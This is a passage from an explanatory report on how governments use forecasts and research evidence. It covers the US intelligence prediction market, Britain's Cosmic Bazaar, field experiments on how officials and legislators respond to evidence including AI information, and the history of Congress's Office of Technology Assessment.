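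Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, objected that the five readers had given their own forecasts just before estimating the reports'. Readers who forecast well themselves also found better forecasts in the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five. The study may therefore have measured the readers more than the reports. Mandel's reanalysis gives these averages:

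| Source of the forecast | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| The ICPM | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecast, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Forecast that readers attributed to the report | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecast, after reading the report | 0.150 |

Five people working alone matched the market. They did slightly better after reading the reports, but that difference was not statistically significant, and by then they had seen newer information. Mandel concluded that the study neither confirmed nor ruled out a benefit from the market, and proposed giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way. The agencies had no scores of their own to settle the matter. In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, Friedman and Zeckhauser complained that the agencies did not systematically check their estimates against events.

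### Why analysts left the forecasts alone

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people between June 2021 and May 2022, whose jobs had ranged from regional analyst to National Security Advisor. They sorted the answers under five possible barriers. Fifteen interviewees cited bureaucratic politics, 14 cited decision-makers' lack of interest, and 12 cited ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were. Only two cited difficulty of use, and two cited a lack of transparency.

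The interviewees were giving opinions about causes, and they already knew the forecasting programmes. Samotin and colleagues found many of them through those programmes, and Horowitz had been an investigator on the Good Judgment Project. The programmes' history provides a partial check on what the interviewees said.

The decline of the US Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM) seems best explained by its lack of a senior customer. No office had the job of bringing the market's forecasts into reports, and both bodies that ran it gave it up. One interviewee thought analysts would supply crowd forecasts as soon as a high-ranking reader asked to see "the crowdsource box". *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) lists 14 US forecasting programmes since 1994. By 2022, 11 had closed and the ICPM had lost its funding. Many were research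 projects with planned end dates, so closure alone does not mean failure. But a successful research project needs an operating office to take it over, and these programmes rarely had one.

The choice of questions mattered too. To compare the teams, IARPA needed questions with clear answers that would be known soon. An official deciding whether to evacuate an embassy has different needs. One interviewee complained that the organisers concentrated on "asking things that can be measured" and made analysis more accurate without making it more useful. Another said that few major foreign policy choices depend on whether an event has a 20% or 40% chance of happening.

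Many judgements that analysts write for policymakers are hard to turn into questions that can be scored. Stastny and Lehner drafted 99 questions from the agencies' own reports, and 28 were too vague to pass the "clairvoyance test". A question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant.

The evidence that analysts feared for their careers is weaker. Some interviewees thought that mid-level officials disliked having a record of their errors, but one of them was openly speculating. Thousands of staff volunteered for a market that scored them, which suggests that analysts were not generally afraid to forecast. Citing the market in a report is riskier, since the crowd may contradict the author or the author's manager, and the market counts a junior analyst's view as much as a senior one's. Mandel cites earlier work that found analysts' forecasts were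 more underconfident on questions that mattered more to policy, and suggests that pressure to account for mistakes is a possible reason. Analysts also had little to gain, and one who never used the forecasts had assumed that the market was for bored colleagues without a real job.

The rules for established reports also made the forecasts harder to use. One interviewee said that the ICPM's output was hard to cite in the form that finished reports require. The agencies' analytic standards define "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80%, so an analyst could leave a sentence unchanged even if the market moved from 58% to 78%. Even the defined words are interpreted inconsistently. When Ciocca and colleagues asked officials what "moderately likely" meant, most answers fell between 50% and 75%.

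The absence of reasons did fairly little harm. Only two interviewees blamed a lack of transparency, because few forecasts circulated widely enough for this to become a common complaint. But when Samotin and colleagues asked what should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, people wanted to know who had taken part, how the method worked and how well it had done before. One said that readers struggled to interpret a probability without the logic behind it. Traders on the ICPM could exchange their reasons, but neither programme systematically turned them into something a policymaker could read.

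Nearly half the interviewees thought better publicity about the market's accuracy would have helped. Given Mandel's objections, even a well-informed analyst could have doubted that the market was more accurate than the agency's own reports.

### Cosmic Bazaar

The British government started its own tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. Forecasters submit probabilities instead of trading in a market. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reported that 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts in the first year. They could use only public information. At any time, 30 to 40 questions were open, on subjects such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and covid rates. The site ranks forecasters by accuracy. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* reports that they forecast anonymously,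 so a junior official can disagree with a senior one at little risk.

Cosmic Bazaar also has an owner, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who is responsible for raising analytical standards across government. The ICPM failed because it had no such owner. The Economist reported that about 200 people forecast regularly on Cosmic Bazaar each month. Ciocca and colleagues present it as a possible model for the United States, but their evidence is mostly the number and variety of participants. They give no accuracy scores and no example of a decision that a forecast influenced. Participation is a poor guide to whether forecasts get used. The ICPM had ten times as many forecasts as Cosmic Bazaar had by November 2021, yet finished reports contained almost no sign of them.

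### Attempts at repair

Some proposals for improving the tournaments would change how questions are chosen. Interviewees suggested taking them from the National Security Strategy or from the tasks that the president's National Security Council sets. Ciocca and colleagues proposed letting policymakers submit questions and having an editor translate them into precise ones.

One question is rarely enough, so forecasters sometimes use several related ones. Suppose the health ministry from the earlier example asks whether AI will make attacks on hospitals much worse by 2028. That question is too vague to score. The ministry could instead ask how many hospitals will lose access to patient records in 2027, and whether a public model will take control of at least 15 of 20 test networks by June of that year. If both forecasts rise, the ministry has a reason to bring its spending forward.

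Conditional questions relate even more directly to the decision. Forecasters could estimate the chance of a serious break-in if the ministry separates patient records from the internet, and the chance if it doesn't. ACE's aims included forecasts of this kind. They are harder to check because the ministry will take only one of the two options, so nobody can score the forecast for the other.

Another proposal is to put forecasts in documents that senior officials already read, such as the President's Daily Brief. Three-fifths of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees would require analysts to mention a relevant crowd forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Opponents expected analysts to treat the requirement as a formality. Ciocca and colleagues describe a milder rule, under which analysts may ignore the forecasting platform but must explain any contradiction of it. Their 25 interviews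 appear to be the same ones Samotin and colleagues used, so their paper is not independent support for the idea.

Agencies have also used outside forecasters. In 2017 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published a case study of the State Department's Bureau of International Narcotics and Law Enforcement Affairs, which used Good Judgment's tournaments. In February 2022 the University of Maryland and the company Cultivate Labs opened INFER, a public forecasting platform intended to inform US officials. An agency that uses an outside service doesn't have to recruit forecasters, but someone inside still has to choose the questions and take the answers to a decision-maker.

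In 2022, officials interviewed by Ciocca and colleagues put the chance that the US government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years at 74% on average. In December 2024, the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* was still urging the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to adopt the method.

### Forecasting AI

AI was among the first subjects of INFER, now the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In February 2023, INFER announced that it and Cosmic Bazaar would ask their own forecasters the same questions, on topics including AI and biofuels, and compare the results (INFER, 2023). Cosmic Bazaar had about 2,000 forecasters by then.

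A tournament on AI may need different forecasters from a tournament on elections and wars, since superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress by more than AI experts did. In 2022, Technicalities and colleagues suggested, with 40% confidence, that in fields as complex as machine learning it might be better to recruit competent practitioners who enjoy forecasting than to rely on generalists. An agency could test this cheaply by putting the same AI questions to both groups and scoring their forecasts.

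In 2026 the British government also set out five scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from slower progress than expected to a take-off (Global Government Forum, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, 2026). The scenarios have no probabilities attached and need no scoring. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of forecasting methods for diplomats, found robust evidence for forecasts based on human judgement but little for foresight, the family of methods that includes scenarios. The review treats this as a reason for caution and more testing, because foresight practitioners have shown little interest in measuring whether their methods work.

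## Experiments on how officials and legislators respond to evidence

The explanations for why analysts ignored crowd forecasts came mostly from interviews. Other researchers have tested such explanations with experiments. They randomly choose which policymakers receive evidence, then compare what the two groups go on to believe or do. Most of the evidence concerned taxes, schools or savings, and one experiment used material about AI.

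### Brazilian mayors and reminder letters

For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with Brazil's national confederation of municipalities at its 2016 convention for newly elected mayors. They randomly invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors in their sample to a 45-minute session on sending reminder letters to taxpayers. A local presenter explained what an impact evaluation is, showed a template letter and reported that such letters had raised tax payments in several randomised trials. Attendees left with a printed summary.

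Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended the session. Interviewers who did not know which group each mayor was in phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, reached 81% of them, and asked whether they sent reminders. About 32% of the control group did. Attending the session raised the share by 10.3 percentage points (standard error 5.3, 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points), so the effect could be large or close to zero. This estimate applies only to mayors who chose to attend. Averaged over all invited mayors, the effect is roughly four points.

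The information also reached tax officials in the invited municipalities, who gave more accurate estimates of how well the letters work, though only their mayors had been invited.

In a separate experiment, 764 municipal officials could give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States to get the results of a study on early childhood programmes. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. These officials were interested in the evidence, whereas 14 of the 25 people interviewed about American intelligence forecasts had blamed decision-makers' lack of interest.

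The mayors who attended the session on reminder letters did not have to find the research, judge it or work out what it meant for a town hall. The measure was also cheap, uncontroversial and within their power to adopt. A forecast that AI systems will soon complete month-long programming tasks does not come with a ready-made measure like this. Hjort and colleagues add that a recommendation without any research behind it might have worked as well.

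### American cities that tested a policy and dropped it

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) follows up on 73 trials run in 30 US cities between 2015 and 2019. The trials gave each city local evidence on a question it had chosen. The cities worked with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a "nudge unit" that tests small changes to how governments communicate. In one trial, some people with unpaid traffic fines received the usual letter and others received a simpler one. From March 2021, the researchers asked every department involved whether it still used the version it had tested.

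Cities had adopted it in 27% of cases. The rate varied with the features of the trial:

| Feature of the trial | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| The new version did worse than the old one | 25% |
| It did better, but the difference was not statistically significant | 25% |
| It did significantly better | 30% |
| Its effect was in the smallest third | 17% |
| Its effect was in the largest third | 38% |
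| The city's contact for the trial had since left | 19% |
| The contact still worked for the city | 33% |
| The city had created a new communication for the trial | 12% (6 of 52) |
| The city had altered a communication it already sent | 67% (14 of 21) |

The last two rows differ by 55 points, whereas academics and nudge-unit staff who predicted the results had expected a gap of 11. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to organisational inertia. If a city already sent a letter, somebody had the job of sending it, and adopting the result only meant changing the wording. If the trial had created the letter, someone had to decide to keep sending it, and usually nobody did. Paper and postage costs probably don't explain the gap, because it was similar for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send.

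The trials randomly assigned residents to letters, but whether a trial used an existing letter was not random, so the 55-point gap is a correlation. It remained after every adjustment the researchers made, including comparisons within the same city. The evidence may also matter more than the overall result suggests. Adoption more than doubled from the third of trials with the smallest effects to the third with the largest. That difference was not statistically significant, but each third contained only about 24 trials.

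The researchers also asked city staff what would most help them adopt a successful result. They surveyed staff from 25 trials that had found positive effects but had not led to adoption, and 45 city policymakers who had taken no part in the trials. Both groups rated priority from decision-makers among the most helpful factors, and stronger evidence and simple reminders as the least helpful. The US intelligence agencies' prediction market had a similar problem, since no senior reader asked for its forecasts and no existing report had a place for them. A ministry might therefore get more use from a forecast by adding it to an existing annual risk assessment than by commissioning a better forecast.

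### How officials weigh a result

Before officials act on a result, they have to decide how far it should change their minds. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, measured this with a simple equation:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (result − old estimate)

If k is 0, the reader ignores the result, and if k is 1, the reader adopts it outright. For a reader who follows the rules of probability, k depends on how uncertain the old estimate and the result are:

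k = variance of old estimate / (variance of old estimate + variance of result)

Suppose an official expects a model to break into six of 20 simulated hospital networks, then reads about a test in which it broke into 12. If the official's guess and the test are equally uncertain, k, the weight given to the test, is 0.5 and the new estimate should be nine. If the test's standard deviation is twice that of the guess, its variance is four times as large, so k falls to 0.2 and the estimate should be about seven.

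Vivalt and Coville ran their experiment with 400 people connected with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were aid-agency staff and researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a school-enrolment programme, saw hypothetical results with randomly varied effect sizes and confidence intervals, and then assigned probabilities again.

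Participants updated more on results above their expectations than on results equally far below. In one of the main comparisons, k was 0.17 higher for the better-than-expected results. Participants also discounted results with wide confidence intervals too little, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of three main tests. Vivalt and Coville simulated how these biases would affect someone who read six typical studies. That reader would expect an effect of 4.5 points, compared with 4.1 for a perfectly rational reader with the same starting beliefs, and the reader's range of likely effects would be 31% too narrow.

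The policymakers started with higher expectations than the researchers and were surer of them, even though they knew the programmes less well. The experiment did not find that policymakers were more biased than researchers in how they responded to new results, but it included only about 80 policymakers, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

A bias towards good news would have a less predictable effect on how officials read AI forecasts. Officials generally want a school programme to work, but a steep rise in time horizons may be welcome in an economics ministry and alarming in a security agency, so the two could interpret the same chart differently.

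The finding about uncertainty applies more directly to estimates of AI capabilities. A reader who neglects intervals will remember METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 and forget how wide the range around it was. Vivalt and Coville found that people took better account of precision when they saw a study's sample size instead of an equivalent confidence interval. A briefing might therefore convey the uncertainty better by stating how few long tasks METR had, and how few of those it had timed people on.

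Reporting sample sizes only partly solves the problem. In the Brazilian experiment on early childhood programmes, one study was about 11 times as large as another, so by the same logic it should have carried about 11 times as much weight relative to officials' prior beliefs, but it carried only 1.8 times as much. People may take uncertainty more seriously when they are allocating money. Vivalt and Coville asked participants to divide real funds, and those who saw wide intervals gave 8.4 percentage points less to the programme in question and 5.7 points more to further research.

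Officials also consider where evidence comes from. Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, asked policymakers to choose between hypothetical programmes. The policymakers would accept an effect on enrolment 5.4 points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme, and 6.4 points smaller if the evaluation evidence came from their own country. Nakajima (2021) found that education officials in US states and districts also preferred studies from places like their own, but did not prefer experiments to observational research. If the same holds for AI, a ministry may give more weight to a test by its own country's AI safety institute than to an equally good foreign one.

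Research to Action's *Informing civil servants to make better decisions* (2019) describes work by Daniel Rogger and Ravi Somani in Ethiopia, where incentives to gather evidence before making decisions significantly reduced errors in officials' beliefs.

### When the evidence is unwelcome

Unlike the Brazilian mayors, who heard that a policy worked, the officials in Briscese and List's *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* (2024) learned that one had failed. Many US states offer families a small payment for opening a college savings account. Working with the Illinois treasurer's office, Briscese and List tested these payments by emailing 150,000 residents. Nobody in the control group opened an account, compared with one person offered $10, 11 offered $50, and nine offered $100.

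They then surveyed 143 officials from state treasurers' offices and similar agencies, out of about 1,200 they had invited. The officials had to forecast the results of a smaller pilot of the same trial, with a chance to win a voucher if they came close. On average they expected 5% of the control group to open an account, but only one person in 1,875 did. The researchers then showed the pilot's results to about half the officials, chosen at random.

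Those who saw them lowered their forecasts for the full trial. Given a hypothetical $100,000, they also moved money from expanding the payments to trials of other ideas. Yet they seemed less interested in policy experiments on two other measures. Their average interest in a meeting about a national research consortium was 60%, against 67% in the control group (p = 0.09), and 4% clicked on links to learn more about policy experiments, against 11% (p = 0.06). Briscese and List call this experiment aversion, but neither difference is significant at the usual 5% level, and the second is based on a handful of clicks.

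The same survey of 1,200 members of the public suggests a reason for officials to be wary. Learning the disappointing results did not reduce support for policy experiments, but it lowered trust in the competence and integrity of the agency running the trial. A short explanation of why such results are useful restored some of the trust in competence but not in integrity. A ministry that publishes and scores forecasts will also have to publish its misses, and could lose public trust in the same way.

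In a plan registered under the same title in May 2026, Briscese and List (2026) set out a follow-up with 100 to 300 US state policymakers. All will read about a trial in which telling employees how much their colleagues saved failed to raise pension contributions. One group will see the results, another will see the results with an explanation of why the study is reliable, and a control group will see neither. The explanation should help if officials turn away from experiments because they doubt the study, but make little difference if they dislike unwelcome findings. Participants will also divide 100 lottery tickets between two prizes: help from academics in evaluating a policy of their choice, and a $1,000 gift to charity. This should measure how much they want evidence better than clicks on a link.

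### Emails about AI to state legislators

The experiment closest to AI forecasting took place in late 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six messages at random. Each message combined one of three kinds of content with a framing of AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics.

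Some legislators received expert information, which consisted of neutral facts about AI and a fact sheet. Others received a story. According to Schiff and Schiff, one story was about competition between the United States and China, and another was about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. The control message only described the think tank and linked to its website. Every message invited the legislator to a webinar in December 2021. The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked through to the material, clicked to register for the webinar or attended it.

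Expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28% over the control message, and stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories work as well as expert information, even on a technical subject. The ethical framing drew as much engagement as the economic one, regardless of the legislator's party.

These are relative increases, so their practical importance depends on how many legislators responded to the control message. Each group had about 2,400 offices. If 2% responded to the control message, expert information would engage about 62 offices instead of 49, a 28% increase, and stories would engage about three more than expert information. If 20% responded, expert information would add more than 130 offices. The experiment measured clicks and webinar registrations, which fall under the first of the four steps, acquiring information. A legislator who clicks on a story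 about a wrongful arrest may not understand AI any better as a result.

Offices in American state legislatures with more capacity engaged much more with both stories and expert information. Some of these legislatures meet for about a month a year, while others have many full-time staff. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma, because the legislatures with the least access to information are probably the ones that most need it. This gap is an argument for fellowships that place scientists in legislators' offices.

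Legislatures' resources were not randomly assigned, so the pattern could reflect something simpler than skill, such as having someone whose job is to read the emails. Legislators in states without any AI laws were also more likely to engage. This seems at odds with the idea of lockout, in which an organisation that knows little about a field stops noticing news about it. But clicking on an email takes almost no effort, and lockout may occur later, when the reader has to make sense of the material.

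In a field experiment in Denmark, described in *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?*, Senninger and Seeberg tested whether politicians take more interest in public concern about a problem, rival parties' attention to it, news stories or statistics. They emailed more than 6,000 political candidates an invitation to view a tailored report. Statistics and public opinion drew the most interest, according to *Why Politicians Click*, a summary of the study. Stories may therefore have no special advantage over a clear number.

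The other experiment was about how information spreads within a legislature. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Adam Zelizer described briefing about 75 legislators in a southern US state. He briefed each one on four bills, picked at random from 16. According to the Niskanen Center, legislators take cues from their best-informed colleagues and change their minds when those colleagues do. If so, an adviser with little time could have more influence by explaining an AI forecast thoroughly to a few committee members than by emailing the whole chamber.

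A message that worked equally well with both parties in 2021 might divide them now. American AI policymaking looked bipartisan in its early years, and *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, examines how that changes.

### Beliefs about AI

Only one of these experiments used an AI forecast as its treatment, and it tested members of the public, not officials. In March 2024 Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults. Three groups each read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions to arrive in a different year: 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group saw no date.

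*People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), UC Merced's account of the study, reports that the forecast dates had little effect on when people expected job losses or which policies they supported, such as retraining or a universal basic income. Together, the forecasts modestly raised worry about unemployment, but 2060 was the only date that did so significantly on its own. The researchers suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible than an imminent date. According to the university's account, shorter timelines also made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the 2060 result.

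Officials might react differently, since some of them will have to act on the forecast. But the study raises a problem for anyone who briefs them, because readers may doubt the forecaster when a forecast is far from what they already believe. Many officials could react that way to METR's current trend.

Some senior officials expect rapid advances in AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 current and former US national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that most expected systems resembling artificial general intelligence within a few years, and superintelligence soon after. More than half said the risk of losing control of AI, possibly leading to catastrophe, was at or above the level they considered acceptable.

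This is much sooner than the conditional median of 2050 from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, but the two surveys used different definitions, so the gap doesn't show that officials expect faster progress than experts do. The security survey's sample was also small, and 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy. A speaker at the launch said 70% of respondents think AI already raises the risk of biological weapons and 33% expect it to do so within two to three years. These figures add up to more than 100%, so either the answers overlapped or one of the figures is wrong.

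The survey recorded what respondents believed but not where those beliefs came from, which a larger poll by Penta Group addresses. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*, Penta surveyed 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and the agencies. It found that 27% said AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025 and level with experts and web searches. Six in ten use AI at least once a day, most often for background research on policies and issues. Many officials who want to know what a time horizon means will therefore ask a chatbot. How well the government understands the measurement now depends partly on the quality of the chatbot's answer, including whether it mentions the 50% success rate.

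### Testing an AI forecast in a ministry

The experiments cover different steps between a finding and a decision:

| Study | What chance decided | Last step the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | Which email a legislative office received | Acquire: clicks and webinar places |
| Vivalt and Coville | Which results participants saw | Understand: revised estimates, plus a small allocation of funds |
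| Briscese and List | Which officials saw a trial's results | Understand: revised forecasts, plus interest in more research |
| Hjort and colleagues | Which mayors received an invitation | Act: letters sent up to two years later |
| DellaVigna and colleagues | Which residents received a new message | Act: messages still in use years later |

The two studies that tracked whether evidence led to action both concerned routine letters whose effect was already known. Neither isolated the translation step, where Brazil's health secretariat had rated itself weakest. DellaVigna and colleagues also list a study of AI training for 301 Pakistani deputy ministers, but it measured support for AI in policy rather than decisions. None of these studies tested what a ministry does when given a forecast of AI capabilities.

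An experiment to fill that gap could recruit teams from several ministries and regional governments that have a decision to make within a year, such as which software to buy or how to protect hospital records. One group would carry on as usual, and the rest would receive the same AI forecast. Half of the teams receiving the forecast would be randomly assigned to discuss it with a translator. Separately, half would be randomly assigned to find it in a form they already have to complete, such as an annual risk assessment, with a question about what they would change. Some teams would get both and some neither, so researchers could compare the value of a translator with the value of putting the forecast into a routine form.

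The researchers should also vary the forecast. They could show some teams the slower of the two time-horizon projections for May 2028 and other teams the faster one, since the two call for different rules on checking AI-written software. If both sets of teams chose the same rules, the forecast's content would have made no difference, even if every team had cited it. Each team would record a provisional decision, then see the other projection before making its final decision.

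The study would measure each of the four steps. Computer logs would show who opened the forecast. A short quiz would test whether readers know what a 50% success rate means and how wide the interval is. Graders who don't know which group a team was in could judge whether its advice connects the forecast to the decision. Eighteen months later, minutes and budgets would show what the team did. Because a careful reader may rightly change nothing, graders would need the team's reasons as well as a count of changed decisions. A second survey of beliefs could detect conceptual use.

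The number of teams depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs approximately

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where p and q are the shares of teams that act in the two groups. Detecting a rise from 32% to 42%, about the size of the effect on mayors who attended the Brazilian session, takes roughly 360 teams in each group. Detecting a rise from 12% to 42%, little more than half the gap between new and existing letters in the American cities, takes about 30. No ministry has 720 comparable teams, so a single government could realistically test for large effects, such as those that existing routines may have, but not for small ones.

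Researchers should randomize whole teams, and preferably whole offices, because colleagues talk to each other, as the Brazilian tax officials' improved estimates suggest. The forecast would also become outdated during the study, so if teams joined over a year, later teams would need a newer one. The researchers would then have to compare only teams that started at about the same time.

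## The US Office of Technology Assessment and its successors

From 1972 to 1995 the US Congress had its own agency for studying technology, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Its staff examined subjects such as energy, medicine and weapons, estimated what a new technology was likely to do, and set out how Congress could respond. They published about 750 documents. Since Congress stopped funding the office, some members have been trying to bring it back, most recently in October 2026, with AI as a main reason.

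Congress created OTA partly because it distrusted its other sources. As federal research spending climbed in the 1960s, the committees overseeing it relied on expert witnesses from the executive agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) points out that these were also the people who would spend the money. Representative Charles Mosher, one of the office's founders, complained that Congress was "outmanned and outgunned". Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) adds that members wanted power against the executive branch as well as knowledge, and expresses doubt that today's parties have the same motive. AI companies are now in much the same position as the agencies were in the 1960s, because many of the people who understand the newest systems work for firms with a stake in the rules.

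### How the office worked

The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 set the rules for who could start an Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) study, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) describes in detail. The chair of any congressional committee could ask for a study, either personally or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. An ordinary member of Congress had to persuade a chair. OTA's board could also order a study, and the director could start one after consulting the board.

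The board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, and the director was a nonvoting member. The chair alternated between the chambers every two years. The board set policy, appointed the director for up to six years and could issue subpoenas. An advisory council, made up of ten outsiders plus the heads of two other congressional agencies, reviewed OTA's work when the board asked. Emilio Daddario, who had first proposed the office, later said the council's role was ill-defined.

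OTA's budget grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995. Congress capped OTA's permanent staff at 143 for the agency's last decade. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican on the board, said in 1995 that 58% of the permanent staff held doctorates. A staff of that size could not cover every technology, so OTA hired contractors for particular studies. It reported 210 work-years in fiscal 1993, which probably includes contractors.

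Contractors often joined early to help define the question. OTA then convened a panel of experts and interested parties who disagreed with each other, and sent drafts to outside reviewers. *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (Graves and Schuman, 2020) reports that an assessment took 18 months on average and could run to hundreds of pages. Each assessment set out the advantages and drawbacks of policy options without recommending one. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that many members of Congress don't want to be told what to do and prefer a trustworthy account of their choices. OTA was therefore a translator and left the fourth step, acting, to the committees.

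### From a request to a law

In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to give many more government employees polygraph (lie detector) tests, partly to find the sources of leaks. Representative Jack Brooks, who chaired the House Committee on Government Operations, asked OTA to review the evidence that the tests worked. *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing*, which OTA published that November, found some evidence that polygraphs could help when investigators questioned suspects about a particular crime, but very little that screening large numbers of employees could identify untrustworthy people.

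Screening is so much harder because nearly everyone tested is innocent. If 10 of 10,000 employees leak secrets and the test is right 90% of the time, it would catch nine of the leakers and also accuse 999 innocent people. A committee that knew only the 90% figure would probably approve the test.

Opponents of screening drew on the review in later debates. In 1988 Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which bars most private employers from testing job applicants but exempts the government, whose plans had prompted the study. Unions and civil liberties groups had also campaigned for the law, so it is unknown how much OTA contributed. The study's influence was probably closer to what Weiss called conceptual use than to a direct answer to Brooks's question.

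The polygraph study was quick by OTA's standards because its staff reviewed existing research instead of carrying out a full assessment, but the law still took another five years.

### Why OTA tried to stay neutral

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argues that OTA's neutrality came from its position more than from the character of its staff. He reasons that experts who serve a single master, such as a president, do best by helping that master's cause. OTA served two chambers, two parties and dozens of committees, so a report that favoured one side would make enemies among people who controlled its budget. Its safest strategy was to be useful to everyone and take no side.

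OTA's early years only partly fit this argument. The board was evenly split between the parties from the start, but the office soon looked partisan. By 1977, according to Erica Goldman's *Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), the first director had resigned, a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the agency, and the board's Republican vice chair had quit. Some board members had their own aides working inside OTA. But the office changed after appropriators cut its budget, the kind of punishment Bimber's argument relies on. The board stopped choosing staff and advisory panels, and John Gibbons, director from 1979, made it a priority to stay out of party fights.

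The new arrangement faced its hardest test in 1984, when the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a background paper on space-based missile defence, a favourite project of President Reagan's. The paper, by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, cast doubt on the project. Experts from the missile defence programme and from Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, questioned the paper's accuracy. Gibbons asked three outside analysts to review it, and OTA let it stand after they advised against withdrawal. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected that the three had already been unsympathetic to missile defence. In 1988 an Associated Press headline called OTA a "nonpartisan player", though Senator Jesse Helms was still attacking the office over missile defence that year.

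In Statecraft's interview *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, a historian of the office credits its balance between the two chambers of Congress and its effort to stay out of arguments about values. Richard Sclove, in a report for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, objected that no assessment can avoid values entirely, because somebody has to choose which effects to study and which options to list. A study of AI agents in hospitals, for example, would read differently if its panel included nurses' unions as well as software companies. OTA dealt with this by putting people who disagreed with each other on its panels, which made the choices visible but didn't remove them.

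### The complaints against it

The most common complaint about OTA, from friends as well as critics, was that it was slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said its reports too often came well after Congress had decided. OTA's defenders pointed to the briefings, testimony, memoranda and informal conversations that its staff provided during a study. Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, noted in 2006 that many of the reports were still useful. Their lasting value is a good defence of them as scholarship, but it didn't help committees that had to vote before a report was finished. In its early years, OTA had faced the opposite criticism, that it produced too many short analyses.

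Critics also accused OTA of bias. In 1980 the journalist Donald Lambro wrote that its studies reflected Kennedy's concerns, and the missile defence paper convinced many Republicans that the office leaned left. Grassley, however, called it one of Congress's few truly neutral sources. Peha suggested a structural cause for the suspicion. Democrats had controlled the House throughout OTA's existence, so Republicans had reason to see any congressional agency as belonging to the other side. The board's even split between the parties could not fully correct for this, because committee chairs requested the studies and the House chairs were always Democrats.

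A third complaint was duplication. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the 1995 bill that ended OTA's funding, said other congressional agencies could do the same work. He named the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal programmes, and the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions. He also mentioned the National Academies, which advise government on science. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists, and that the research service was already busy.

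Events after OTA closed mostly support Inouye. Congress's requests to the National Academies rose from an average of about 22 per two-year Congress to 59 in 1997 and 1998, then returned to the earlier level by 2002. GAO published its first technology assessment in November 2002, seven years after the vote, and had completed 16 by April 2020. OTA had published about 50 documents a year at its height, though many were shorter than a full assessment.

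Critics also objected that OTA served too few people. Committee chairs sent it more requests than it could handle, but most members could not order a study and had little contact with the office. Goldman concludes that OTA earned credibility and legitimacy but never became salient to enough members, and that it closed for lack of demand. This also shows a weakness in the neutrality that Bimber described, since an agency that takes no side gives nobody a strong reason to defend it.

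### How Congress closed it

In the 1994 elections, Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years after promising to cut committee staff by a third. According to Graves and Schuman, the new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, wanted to eliminate an agency within Congress to justify deeper cuts in the executive branch. They consider this symbolic motive far more important than resentment over missile defence or the belief that OTA's staff leaned left. OTA took less than 1% of Congress's own budget, and the committees that used it were facing cuts themselves. A Heritage Foundation witness told appropriators in April 1995 that OTA did good and useful work, but still argued for abolishing it.

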